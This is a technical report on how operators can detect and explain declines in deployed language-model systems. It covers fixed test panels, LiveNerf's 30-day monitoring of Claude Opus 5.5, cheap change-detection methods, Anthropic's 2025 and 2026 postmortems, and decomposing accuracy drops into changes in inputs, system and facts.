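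Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do (its capability) from what it does in response to a particular prompt (its behaviour). They say a model gets its capabilities from pretraining, which takes months and which developers never repeat for the same model. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it can bring out or suppress a capability. We would therefore expect behaviour to change often and capabilities to stay much the same. The division is less clear now that developers do much more training after pretraining. Even so, a wrong answer to one prompt doesn't prove that a model has lost a capability.

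Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their study. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version answered "composite" about 99% of the time. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have identified about 70% of the composites correctly, so it was not simply answering "prime" every time.

The two results are compatible because the tests used different composite numbers. Chen and colleagues chose composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 82% of the composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a prime factor below 30, which leaves about 5% of the composites in that range. The March version of GPT-4 could apparently recognise many composites with a small factor but hardly any without one.

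The March version scored higher because it wrote out its reasoning. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, and the March version's answers averaged 638 characters, compared with four for the June version. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%. The June version did not follow the instruction and scored 51% with or without it.

It is less clear how much of the March version's reasoning was genuine. In one answer, the model listed the primes up to 139, wrote that none of them divides 19,997, and correctly answered that the number is prime. Narayanan and Kapoor call this pretence because the model didn't write out any divisions. Chen and colleagues count the same answer as correct reasoning, and report that in a second attempt the model went through the primes one by one.

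The tests show that GPT-4's behaviour changed, since the June version stopped writing out its steps, but not whether it could still have done so. To test that, one would try several other prompts that might get it to reason, and compare the best results from each version.

A change in behaviour can break a product even if the model is as capable as before. Chen and colleagues also gave the models 50 easy programming problems and asked for code only. Between March and June, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, its share was 70%. A company that sent the answers straight to another program would have seen most of them fail, even though the code itself had improved. In another test, the prompt asked for a yes or no in square brackets. GPT-4 followed this instruction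 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, when it consistently capitalised the first letter.

The broadband company could therefore score its panel twice, once exactly as its software reads the answers and once ignoring differences in format. If only the first score falls, a small change to the prompt or the software may fix the problem.

### Choosing the prompts

A panel should include questions for each possible correct answer. If the assistant decides whether messages are urgent, the panel should include both urgent and non-urgent messages, and the company should report a separate score for each group. If the assistant's default guess switches, one score will rise and the other will fall.

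Small changes are easiest to detect with questions the system sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Suppose a fault cuts the odds of a right answer by a third. On a question the system gets right half the time, the odds fall from 1:1 to 2:3, so its success rate falls from 50% to 40%. On a question it gets right 99% of the time, the odds fall from 99:1 to 66:1, so its success rate falls only to 98.5%. Results on the easier question also vary less, but detecting the fault with that question alone would still take about 16 times as many answers.

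The company has to run the chosen questions again to get a baseline. Suppose it tries each candidate four times and keeps those with mixed results. A question with a true success rate of 95% has about a one in five chance of failing at least once. If it does, it would typically enter the panel with a score of 75% and then appear to improve to 95%, even though nothing had changed.

A control arm is a second set of tests whose results should stay the same, such as questions the system always answers correctly. If these tests suddenly fail, the likely cause is a serious fault or a problem in the testing software, such as an expired password. The company could also run the panel on a small open-weight model on its own computer. Because that model's weights never change, a fall in its score would suggest a problem with the testing software or the grader.

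Finally, the company should make the system worse on purpose and check that the panel's score drops. For example, it could lower the reasoning effort, remove a paragraph from the system prompt, or substitute a cheaper model. If the score doesn't drop after one of these changes, a steady score in June won't rule that change out.

### LiveNerf's test of Opus 5.5

People often suspect AI companies of quietly weakening a model after its release. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) reports the first results of LiveNerf, an open-source project to test this suspicion. LiveNerf began collecting data on September 24, 2026, about two and a half days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5.

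LiveNerf screened 2,336 questions from science, mathematics and general-knowledge tests, asking each one four times. The model got about 97% of them either right every time or wrong every time. LiveNerf asks the 78 questions in its final panel every day, along with a control arm of 12. It keeps the Claude Code version, prompts, settings and grading fixed.

| Period | Accuracy | Median output tokens |
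|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 (baseline) | 58.4% | 588 |
| Days 11–20 | 59.2% | 606 |
| Days 21–30 | 57.1% | 594 |

Neither later period differs from the baseline by more than one standard error (1.8 points). LiveNerf can reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 points or more. The usual formula would give a threshold of 5 points, and LiveNerf's is higher mainly because it requires 99% confidence instead of 95%.

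Such a panel exaggerates how much small changes affect accuracy on ordinary questions. If the other screened questions were unaffected, a 6.6-point fall on the panel would lower accuracy on all 2,336 by only about 0.2 points. So the results are decent evidence against a large decline on exam questions of this kind, but they provide little evidence about coding, long conversations or anything that happened in the first two and a half days.

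NinjaHawk also tested the model at lower reasoning effort. Lowering the effort from high to medium reduced accuracy by 4.2 points (±3.9) and output tokens by 26%. Low effort reduced accuracy by 8.3 points (±4.5) and output tokens by 62%. Token count was therefore a clearer sign of reduced effort than accuracy. The stable token counts in the table are some evidence that nobody lowered the effort during the 30 days.

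When NinjaHawk swapped in the older Opus 5, accuracy fell by 3.8 points. This was within the 6.3-point margin of error, so LiveNerf could not distinguish the two models by accuracy. Output tokens fell by about 23%, which would have been a reason to investigate. The daily measurements include more answers than this trial did, but NinjaHawk has not shown that they include enough to detect such a swap.

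Selecting questions with mixed results also selects faulty questions. In a review of 80 questions, NinjaHawk found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions. A wrong key can give a better model a lower score. LiveNerf kept the panel unchanged and added an analysis of how much the faulty questions matter, since removing questions after seeing the results could bias the results. Checking the answer keys before freezing the panel is easier.

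### Comparing outputs without grading them

Scores can hide changes because they reduce each answer to a pass or a fail. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's accuracy on a US medical exam fell by about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, some for the better. Other tests compare the outputs directly, without grading them.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses maximum mean discrepancy, the measure described earlier for comparing months of prompts, to compare two sources' answers to the same prompt. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions where they have the same token. For example, "The fee is ten pounds" and "The fee is six pounds" match in four of five positions, counting each word as a token. If answers from different sources tend to match in fewer positions than answers from the same source, the sources probably differ.

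Gao and colleagues tested this on models they had altered by storing the weights with fewer digits or by adding a hidden watermark to the text. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. They then compared 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a company serves a model) with copies of Meta's Llama models that they ran themselves, and found that 11 endpoints differed. An outsider has no such copy of a closed model and has to compare the endpoint with its own earlier answers, so the test can only detect changes made after those answers were collected.

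Log-probability tracking needs even less output. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. The values vary a little from one request to the next, so they average each token's log probability over several requests. The difference between two periods is

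S = (1/m) · Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i in each period, and m is the number of tokens. If two tokens average −0.5 and −1.2 in March, and −0.6 and −1.0 in June, S is (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. A permutation test shows whether this is more than noise.

Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small models, for example by fine-tuning them briefly or deleting some weights. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a changed model gets a higher value of S than an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Log-probability tracking reached 0.92, compared with 0.88 for a panel of 100 algebra questions and 0.67 for model equality testing. The difference between log-probability tracking and the algebra panel is within the margin of error, but the panel costs over 2,000 times as much to run.

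They also checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour, for a total of more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. At least one change was probably superficial, because the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

Only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) does without them by looking for "border inputs", prompts for which two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word of the reply. At temperature zero, tiny variations in the calculation decide which word appears. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, so the same word then appears every time. If the unchanged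 model gives each word half the time, three requests with one prompt will all return the same word in one case out of four. This will happen on all five of five such prompts only about once in 1,000 times, so if it does happen, the model has almost certainly changed.

The method flagged eight of 53 endpoints over 23 days. One of the changes matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. The notice is better confirmation than the earlier study had.

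Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test companies that resell access to other companies' models. They ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and count how often it picks each one, which differs between models. Five such questions, asked 50 times each, were enough to distinguish between all 16 models in the study, including successive versions such as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The test can also identify which of several known models is answering.

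| Method | What it compares | What it requires | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Passages of text | Text from the endpoint and a trusted reference | Under $1 per test, or $146 a year if run hourly |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | An endpoint that returns log probabilities | $0.14 a year if run hourly |
| Border inputs | The first word at temperature zero | Text from the endpoint and control of the temperature | $2.20 a year if run hourly |
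| Short-list choices | How often the model picks each option | Text from the endpoint and a trusted reference | Up to 5 cents per test, plus up to $1 for the reference |

The yearly figures use the prices of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

These tests can show that a system has changed, but not that it has gotten worse. In Miao and colleagues' tests, adding a neutral persona to the system prompt caused GPT-6 Sol to be flagged every time, although the model was the same. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints' outputs correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems (R² = 0.39). The tests can also miss changes that matter. Log-probability tracking covers only the first token, so it may not detect a setting that makes answers end sooner.

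It makes sense to run one of the cheap tests every hour and the graded panel whenever that test raises an alarm. The panel should also run on a regular schedule, because the hourly test can miss faults that affect only long answers or a small share of requests.

### Anthropic's investigation of August and September 2025

Anthropic has twice investigated complaints that Claude had got worse, and both times it found real faults. The first complaints came in early August 2025, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces them to three bugs in the software that ran its models.

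The earliest was a routing error that, from August 5, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server, so the error affected some people much more than others. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of requests affected peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%.

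On August 25, a faulty setting on one type of chip, Google's TPU, began to corrupt some outputs. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

The remaining bug was in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPUs. To choose a token quickly, the system used an approximate search for the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 hid the problem until late August, when Anthropic rewrote the surrounding code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying cause. The bug affected Haiku 3.5 and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic does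 not report what share of requests was affected by this bug or by the one that corrupted outputs.

Anthropic's usual checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. They missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. A calculation shows how hard the early routing error was to detect. If a model normally scores 90% and every misrouted request fails, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the score by only 0.7 points. Detecting that reliably would take about 28,000 graded answers from before the change and as many from after it.

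The complaints were hard to interpret for similar reasons. Early on, they looked like normal variation in user feedback. Later, different bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, and many users noticed nothing. Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the routing change, which seemed ordinary. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

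Growing complaints led to an investigation in late August, and users' descriptions of specific symptoms helped engineers separate the causes. The compiler bug was especially hard to find, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Engineers eventually isolated it in a short piece of code that gave the right answer on an ordinary processor but not on a TPU. They had first seen the problem in Haiku 3.5, and later recognised it in users' complaints about Opus 3. They never reproduced it in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

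Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the faulty setting, and replaced the approximate search with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient. It also added a test for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions, and promised to run evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use. The last step matters because a panel that runs only on test servers that work properly cannot detect a routing error. A customer's own panel can also miss one if all its requests go to the same server, so it is better to spread them over separate sessions and times of day.

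### Anthropic's investigation of March and April 2026

The spring 2026 complaints about Claude Code had three causes: lower reasoning effort, a bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. All three affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the instruction also affected Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not say what share of requests each one affected.

Before lowering the default effort, Anthropic had found in tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits. It explained the change in a notice in the program. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. Anthropic identified this cause from customer feedback and restored the higher default on April 7.

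The deletion bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and the faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated tests. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed it in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, which it fixed on April 10. Afterwards, it gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

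The length instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in its final response. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time (ablation) and ran a broader set of evaluations. They found the 3% drop mentioned earlier in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

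Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it edits Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might make the model less capable will go through longer trials and reach users gradually. More Anthropic staff will use the public version of Claude Code, because internal versions had helped hide the deletion bug.

A panel of single questions would have missed that bug however often it ran, because none of its sessions would have been idle for an hour. An operator whose users return to old conversations should therefore include some interrupted sessions. LiveNerf would probably have missed all three changes, because it runs a fixed version of Claude Code and the changes were to the program, not the model. An operator can detect both kinds of change by running the panel through a fixed version of the program and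 through the version its users have. If the score falls only on the users' version, the fault is probably in the program.

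## Divide a drop between changed inputs and a changed system

A fixed panel can show that the system has changed, but customers may have started asking harder questions in the same months. The operator then needs to know how much of the drop each change caused, because reverting an update won't recover the part caused by harder questions.

The broadband company's monthly samples are too small for dividing a drop in accuracy, so this example uses a phone company that grades 1,000 of its support assistant's answers in March and another 1,000 in June. Accuracy falls by 13 points.

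| | Share of requests in March | Accuracy in March | Share of requests in June | Accuracy in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 80% | 95% | 50% | 94% |
| Technical | 20% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| All requests | 100% | 90% | 100% | 77% |

### The mix of questions and the accuracy on each kind

Let p and q be a category's share of requests in March and June, and let e and e′ be its error rates in those months. The average error rate is Σ p·e in March and Σ q·e′ in June. If we add and subtract Σ q·e, the error rate that June's mix would have had at March's accuracy, the change becomes

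Σ q·e′ − Σ p·e = Σ (q − p)·e + Σ q·(e′ − e)

The sum containing (q − p) is the mix effect. The section on harm used it to show that equally large shifts can help or hurt. The sum containing (e′ − e) is the accuracy effect, the change in error within each category.

With March's accuracy in each category, overall accuracy on June's mix would be 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 70 = 82.5%. The change in mix therefore accounts for 7.5 points of the drop, and lower accuracy within the categories accounts for the other 5.5.

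We could also change the accuracy first. March's mix at June's accuracy would score 0.8 × 94 + 0.2 × 60 = 87.2%, so lower accuracy explains 2.8 points of the drop and the mix explains 10.2. Both calculations are correct, but they differ by 2.7 points because the two changes interact. Accuracy fell by 1 point on billing requests and 10 points on technical ones, so the 30% of requests that moved from billing to technical lost an extra 9 points, which lowers the overall score by 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 points. That loss required both changes, so we can attribute it to either one.

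The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published this method in 1955 to compare death rates in populations with different age structures. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, point out that it needs only each category's share and rate, not individual records. It therefore suits companies whose privacy rules let them keep topic labels and grades but not conversations.

Kitagawa offered two versions. One reports the interaction separately, giving 7.5 points for mix, 2.8 for accuracy and 2.7 for both together. The other averages the two orders, giving 8.85 points for mix and 4.15 for accuracy. Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, prefers the average. The US birth rate fell by 3.536 births per 1,000 people between 1940 and 1988. With 1940 as the standard, lower birth rates within age groups explain 2.940 of this and the changed age and sex structure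 explains 0.620, which together are 0.024 too much. Averaging the results from using each year as the standard gives 2.928 and 0.608, which add up exactly. Das Gupta argues that 1940 is no better a standard than 1988.

The interaction is under 1% of the change in the birth rates, so the choice hardly matters there, but it is a fifth of the phone company's drop. The company also has a good reason to prefer one order, because it has to serve June's customers. Restoring March's accuracy in each category would gain 5.5 points on June's mix, while the averaged figure of 4.15 isn't the gain from anything the company could do.

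If the company counts topics across all its requests, so that the shares are nearly exact, the 95% intervals are 7.5 ± 2.0 points for the mix effect and 5.5 ± 4.0 points for the accuracy effect. Most of the uncertainty comes from March's technical questions, because the company graded only 200 of them. With the broadband company's 200 grades a month, the accuracy effect would be 5.5 ± 9 points, which is too wide an interval to show whether accuracy changed.

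Das Gupta warns that effects calculated this way need not be causes. The 5.5 points could come from an update that made the assistant worse or from customers asking harder technical questions than before, and the category averages aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Replaying prompts through both systems

If the phone company has kept March's version of its assistant, it can measure the effect of the system directly:

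1. Save a random sample of prompts from each month, along with any attachments and retrieved documents.
2. Run June's prompts through March's system, and March's prompts through June's system.
3. Have one grader mark all four sets of answers in random order, without knowing which system wrote them.

Suppose the results are as follows.

| | March's prompts | June's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March's system | 90% | 81% |
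| June's system | 88% | 77% |

On June's prompts, the old system scores 81% and the new one 77%, so the system change accounts for 4 points of the drop. The other 9 points come from the prompts. The change in the mix of categories explains 7.5 of those, since March's accuracy in each category would give 82.5% on June's mix. The remaining 1.5 points, from 82.5% to 81%, come from harder prompts within the categories. Adjusting only for the mix would therefore attribute 5.5 points to the assistant, including the 1.5 caused by customers' harder prompts. OpenAI divides the errors in its forecasts of model behaviour in a similar way, as a later section explains.

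The order matters here too. On March's prompts, the new system is only 2 points worse than the old one, because few of them are the technical questions on which it does worst. A fixed panel of March's prompts would show this smaller decline. An operator deciding whether to revert an update should use the 4-point decline on June's prompts, since those are the questions the old system would now be answering.

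Replay is also more precise, because both systems answer the same prompts. Suppose that on June's 1,000 prompts, 70 answers were right with the old system and wrong with the new one, and 30 were wrong with the old system and right with the new one. The difference is 4 ± 1.9 points. The 1.5-point drop attributed to harder prompts is much less certain, at ± 4 points, so the company shouldn't put much effort into explaining it.

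The table is valid only if the same grader marks all four sets of answers, using current answer keys. In this example, no correct answer changed between March and June.

The preserved old version has to include everything the company controlled in March, such as the model, system prompt and retrieval settings. To check it, the company can rerun March's prompts through it. If it scores well below 90%, something is missing from the replay, perhaps the attachments. Replays that involve tools need further precautions, which the next section covers.

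If the supplier has withdrawn March's model, the company can't obtain the 81%. It can still run March's prompts through June's system and compare the resulting 88% with the score for March's stored answers. That would attribute 2 points of the drop to the system and 11 to the prompts, but the company couldn't learn how many points it would gain on June's prompts by returning to the old system.

### Shapley values for several causes

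The number of possible orders grows quickly with more than two causes. The Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint payoff among players, averages each cause's contribution over every order. For two causes, this equals Kitagawa's average.

The phone company has three causes to consider: a changed mix of categories, harder prompts within categories, and the new system. It needs the replay results by category to calculate each cause's Shapley value.

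| | March billing | March technical | June billing | June technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March's system | 95% | 70% | 95% | 67% |
| June's system | 94% | 64% | 94% | 60% |

Each row below changes the causes one at a time, taking accuracy from 90% to 77%. For example, if the system changes first, accuracy falls to 88%. Switching to June's mix of categories then lowers it to 0.5 × 94 + 0.5 × 64 = 79%, and switching to June's harder prompts lowers it to 77%.

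| Order of changes | Mix | Harder prompts | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix, prompts, system | 7.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Mix, system, prompts | 7.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Prompts, mix, system | 8.4 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Prompts, system, mix | 10.2 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| System, mix, prompts | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| System, prompts, mix | 10.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 8.80 | 1.25 | 2.95 |

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses Shapley values to divide a fixed model's drop in performance in a new setting among the factors that may have caused it. The contributions always add up to the total change, and a factor that hasn't changed gets zero. A factor that improved performance gets the opposite sign from one that hurt it. The method reweights existing records to imitate each combination of factors instead of running new tests.

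In their main experiment, they trained a model on hospitals in the Midwestern US to predict deaths in intensive care, then applied it to hospitals in the South, with 250 Southern patients available for the analysis. They had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew that age should matter. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.0366 higher in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this (29.5%) to age. Adding data on older Midwestern patients then reduced the gap between regions by 36.6%, which was better than retraining on the few Southern patients or on both regions' data together.

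The method assumes that the analyst has measured all the relevant variables and knows which ones cause which. This is a strong requirement, but the division isn't well defined without it. Suppose a model predicts Y from X, and both have risen. The analyst should attribute the drop in performance to the change in X if X causes Y, and to the change in Y if Y causes X, though the drop can be identical in both cases. The method also requires every kind of case in the new data to occur in the old data.

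Nobody has a reliable causal diagram for the text customers write, so I would not use this method to divide a chatbot's errors among features of its prompts. Shapley values are more useful for the parts of a system, because the operator can change those deliberately. If an update replaced the model, the system prompt and the retrieval settings, there are 2³ = 8 combinations of old and new parts. The operator can run the same June prompts through all eight and average each part's effect over the possible orders of replacement, without assuming anything about causes. Anthropic has used a version that needs fewer runs, removing lines from a system prompt one at a time, but it can miss a fault that appears only when two lines are present together.

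### Inputs common to both periods

In the calculation so far, every category appeared in both months. Suppose now that 20% of June's requests are technical questions about a new handset. The assistant gets 60% of these right, as it does with other technical questions. We can't say whether its accuracy on them has fallen, because nobody asked about the handset in March.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare accuracy only on inputs common to both periods. They define a shared mix whose weight for each kind of input x is proportional to

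p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The formula's value is zero for anything absent from either period. For the phone company, it gives 0.8 × 0.5/1.3 = 0.308 for billing, 0.2 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.12 for the older technical topics, and 0 for the handset. Scaling these values to add up to 100% makes the shared mix 72% billing and 28% technical.

| Mix of inputs | Error rates in each category | Average error rate |
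|---|---|---|
| March | March | 10.0% |
| Shared | March | 12.0% |
| Shared | June | 15.5% |
| June | June | 23.0% |

The rise from 10% to 12% comes from a shift towards harder questions that were already common in March. The rise from 12% to 15.5% comes from more errors on the same kinds of questions. The last 7.5 points come from questions that were rare or absent in March, including those about the handset.

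The company can do the same calculation without topic labels by training a classifier to tell March's prompts from June's, as it did to detect the shift. If the two samples are the same size, it weights each March prompt by the classifier's probability that the prompt came from June, and each June prompt by the probability that it came from March. A prompt that could only have come from one month gets a weight near zero.

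Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that predict from census data whether someone has a job. A model trained in West Virginia was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a changed relationship between the inputs and the outcome. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left out education, which tends to be higher in Maryland. When they added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

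The method also distinguished between two kinds of biased sample. When the training data had no one over 25, most of the loss came from people unlike any in the training data, and adding people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data had too many young people, the loss from familiar but harder cases was larger, and reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

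In these tests the model stayed the same, so an increase in errors on shared inputs meant that the outcomes had changed or that the inputs lacked some information. For a chatbot, the same increase could also come from an update to the system. An operator can rule out the update by running the old system on the later inputs and comparing its answers across both periods. The method also requires enough overlap between the two periods' inputs, and graded answers from both.

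### Prompts with no earlier counterpart

A common shortcut is to skip the replay and reweight March's grades to match June's mix of requests. Each graded answer gets the weight q(x)/p(x), so if billing falls from 80% of requests to 50%, each billing grade counts as 0.625 of a grade. The weight is undefined for questions about the new handset, because p(x) is zero.

The problem begins before p(x) reaches zero. Suppose one of March's 1,000 graded answers was about the handset, because a customer had read a rumour, and handset questions make up 20% of requests in June. That answer gets a weight of 200, so the estimated score is 20 points higher if it was right than if it was wrong. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is the number of equally weighted grades that would be as informative. Here it is about 25 if the mix of other questions hasn't changed.

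A replay works well for new questions because March's system can answer them even though nobody asked them in March. If both systems get 60% of the handset questions right, reverting the update won't improve that score. Both versions might lack a document about the handset, which the company can test by adding one and rerunning the questions.

It also helps to report the new questions separately. For instance, the company could report an accuracy of 81% on the 80% of June's requests that have counterparts in March, and 60% on the rest. (The 81% here is 65 correct answers for every 80 requests. It happens to equal the old system's replay score but measures something else.)

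### Finding the groups that got worse

An average can hide a serious decline among some customers. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding groups whose error rate has risen by more than a tolerance. The analyst sets the tolerance and the smallest group worth finding in advance. The method uses part of the data to find a badly affected group and the rest to test whether the decline there is real, which limits false alarms from searching many groups.

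In one experiment, a model trained on Nebraska data to predict who has public health insurance was 13.7 points less accurate in Louisiana. The method found a group, about half of the Louisiana data, in which accuracy fell by 19.4 points, and identified demographic variables as a possible explanation. Updating the model only for that group raised its overall AUC from 69.2% to 74.8%. Retraining it for everyone raised the AUC to 73.0%, though the margins of error for the two approaches overlap. Retraining for everyone also made the model worse for some people for whom it had worked well.

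In another experiment, researchers moved a readmission-prediction model from one hospital to another. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average but by 15.4 points in a group containing 42% of the patients. The method flagged the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals' software extracted differently. After the researchers corrected the extraction, the test no longer found a significant decline from changed inputs. By this report's definitions, part of the apparent change in the patients was a change in the system.

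This method doesn't need a causal diagram, but it can easily miss a decline. In a simulation with 8,000 records from each setting, it detected a changed outcome within a small group in 56% of runs, compared with 26% and 6% for two older tests. It also works mainly with tables of named variables. The researchers found drops in accuracy using embeddings of online comments, but an embedding's 768 numbers don't have names, so an operator can't use them to work out what went wrong. Topic, language, prompt length and customer type are more useful variables for a chatbot.

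### Features of the text that nobody measured

The 1.5-point drop from harder prompts within topics is an example of omitted variable bias. Reweighting March's grades by topic gives the old system a predicted score of 82.5% on June's prompts, but it actually scores 81%. The topic labels miss something that affects difficulty, such as vaguer descriptions of faults. Without the replay, the company would have attributed those 1.5 points to a change in the system.

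Lin and colleagues calculate how large such a bias could be. Their worst-case error rate is

estimated error rate + s·σ·ν

Here σ measures how badly the recorded features predict individual grades. ν is the square root of the average squared weight. It is 1 if the two periods look identical and larger if they differ. The analyst chooses s, the assumed strength of the omitted features. s combines how much those features would help predict the grades, how much they would help tell the periods apart, and how closely those two are related.

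For the phone company, σ is 0.28 and ν is 1.25. If s is 0.1, the old system's error rate on June's prompts could be 3.5 points higher than the estimate (0.1 × 0.28 × 1.25 = 0.035), so its accuracy could be as low as 79%. An s of about 0.04 would be enough to explain the 1.5 points. Choosing s is difficult when there is no replay to compare with. Lin and colleagues suggest removing a feature that the company does record and measuring how much the estimate changes.

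The main experiment tested GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems that the model had probably seen in training, and on two altered sets. One changed superficial details such as the numbers, and the other changed the logic of the problems. For both altered sets, the usual reweighting predicted better results than GPT-4.1 achieved, and the gap was larger when the logic had changed.

The result also depended on how the text was represented. Representations from older language models such as BERT showed almost no difference between the original problems and those with changed logic, although the changes were known to make the problems much harder. A company that uses a simple embedding model may therefore get a reassuring estimate because the embeddings miss the important change. The method assumes that the features, if all were recorded, would explain the whole difference, and that every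 kind of input in the new data also occurs in the old. It can't help with the handset questions or with questions whose right answers have changed.

### When the right answers have changed

To measure concept shift, the company can grade March's stored answers twice, once against the facts in March and once against today's. When testing a grader, the company judged each answer only by what was correct at the time, but here it needs both gradings to see how much the right answers have changed.

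Suppose the phone company did change its roaming fee in May, 3% of March's questions were about the fee, and the assistant answered them all correctly at the time. March's responses then score 90% against the old answers and 87% against the new ones. The prompts and responses are identical, so the 3-point difference is entirely due to changed facts. If the other replay scores already use today's facts, the replay starts from 87%, which leaves 10 points of the drop to divide between the prompts and the system.

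The regrading shows which old answers are now wrong, but June's assistant may already give the new fee. The company should ask it March's roaming questions again, with access to today's documents. If it still quotes the old fee, the likely causes are an outdated page or a failure to look up the new one.

Outdated answer keys are common in public tests. For *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked up current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks. One key still gave China as the most populated country, although India has overtaken it. By July 2025, the keys disagreed with the looked-up answers on 24% to 64% of these questions, depending on the benchmark. The 64% is for BoolQ, whose questions have yes-or-no answers, and it is suspiciously high because random answers would disagree with the key only about half the time. In a manual check across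 the benchmarks, about 10% of the looked-up answers didn't match the evidence found, so lookup errors explain some of the disagreement.

On 24% of the time-sensitive questions in one benchmark, GPT-4o mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the answer key was outdated. When Jiang and colleagues gave models the old passages that accompany BoolQ's questions, the models' answers moved towards the outdated key.

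*Facts Fade Fast* (2025) applies the double grading to eight models on medical questions whose accepted answers have changed. Llama 3.3's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 7.4 points higher against the latest answers than against the outdated ones. A model that scored higher against the outdated answers would probably benefit from access to current guidelines.

*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of current Australian clinical policy, provides more direct evidence for this remedy. Of the 153 wrong answers from ten models that the researchers could classify, 66% gave a superseded Australian rule, 22% another country's rule, and 12% a value found in no rule. With live web search, every model's accuracy rose to between 84% and 95%. Search helped even on questions where the easiest answer to find online was outdated or foreign, although the researchers had expected it to hurt there.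 Retraining would be a slow way to fix such errors.

### Choosing a remedy

Reverting is usually the quickest remedy when the old system does better on current prompts. In the phone company's replay, reverting would raise accuracy from 77% to 81%. The other 9 points of the drop need a different remedy. The company should check the results by group before reverting, because an update can help some customers while it hurts others.

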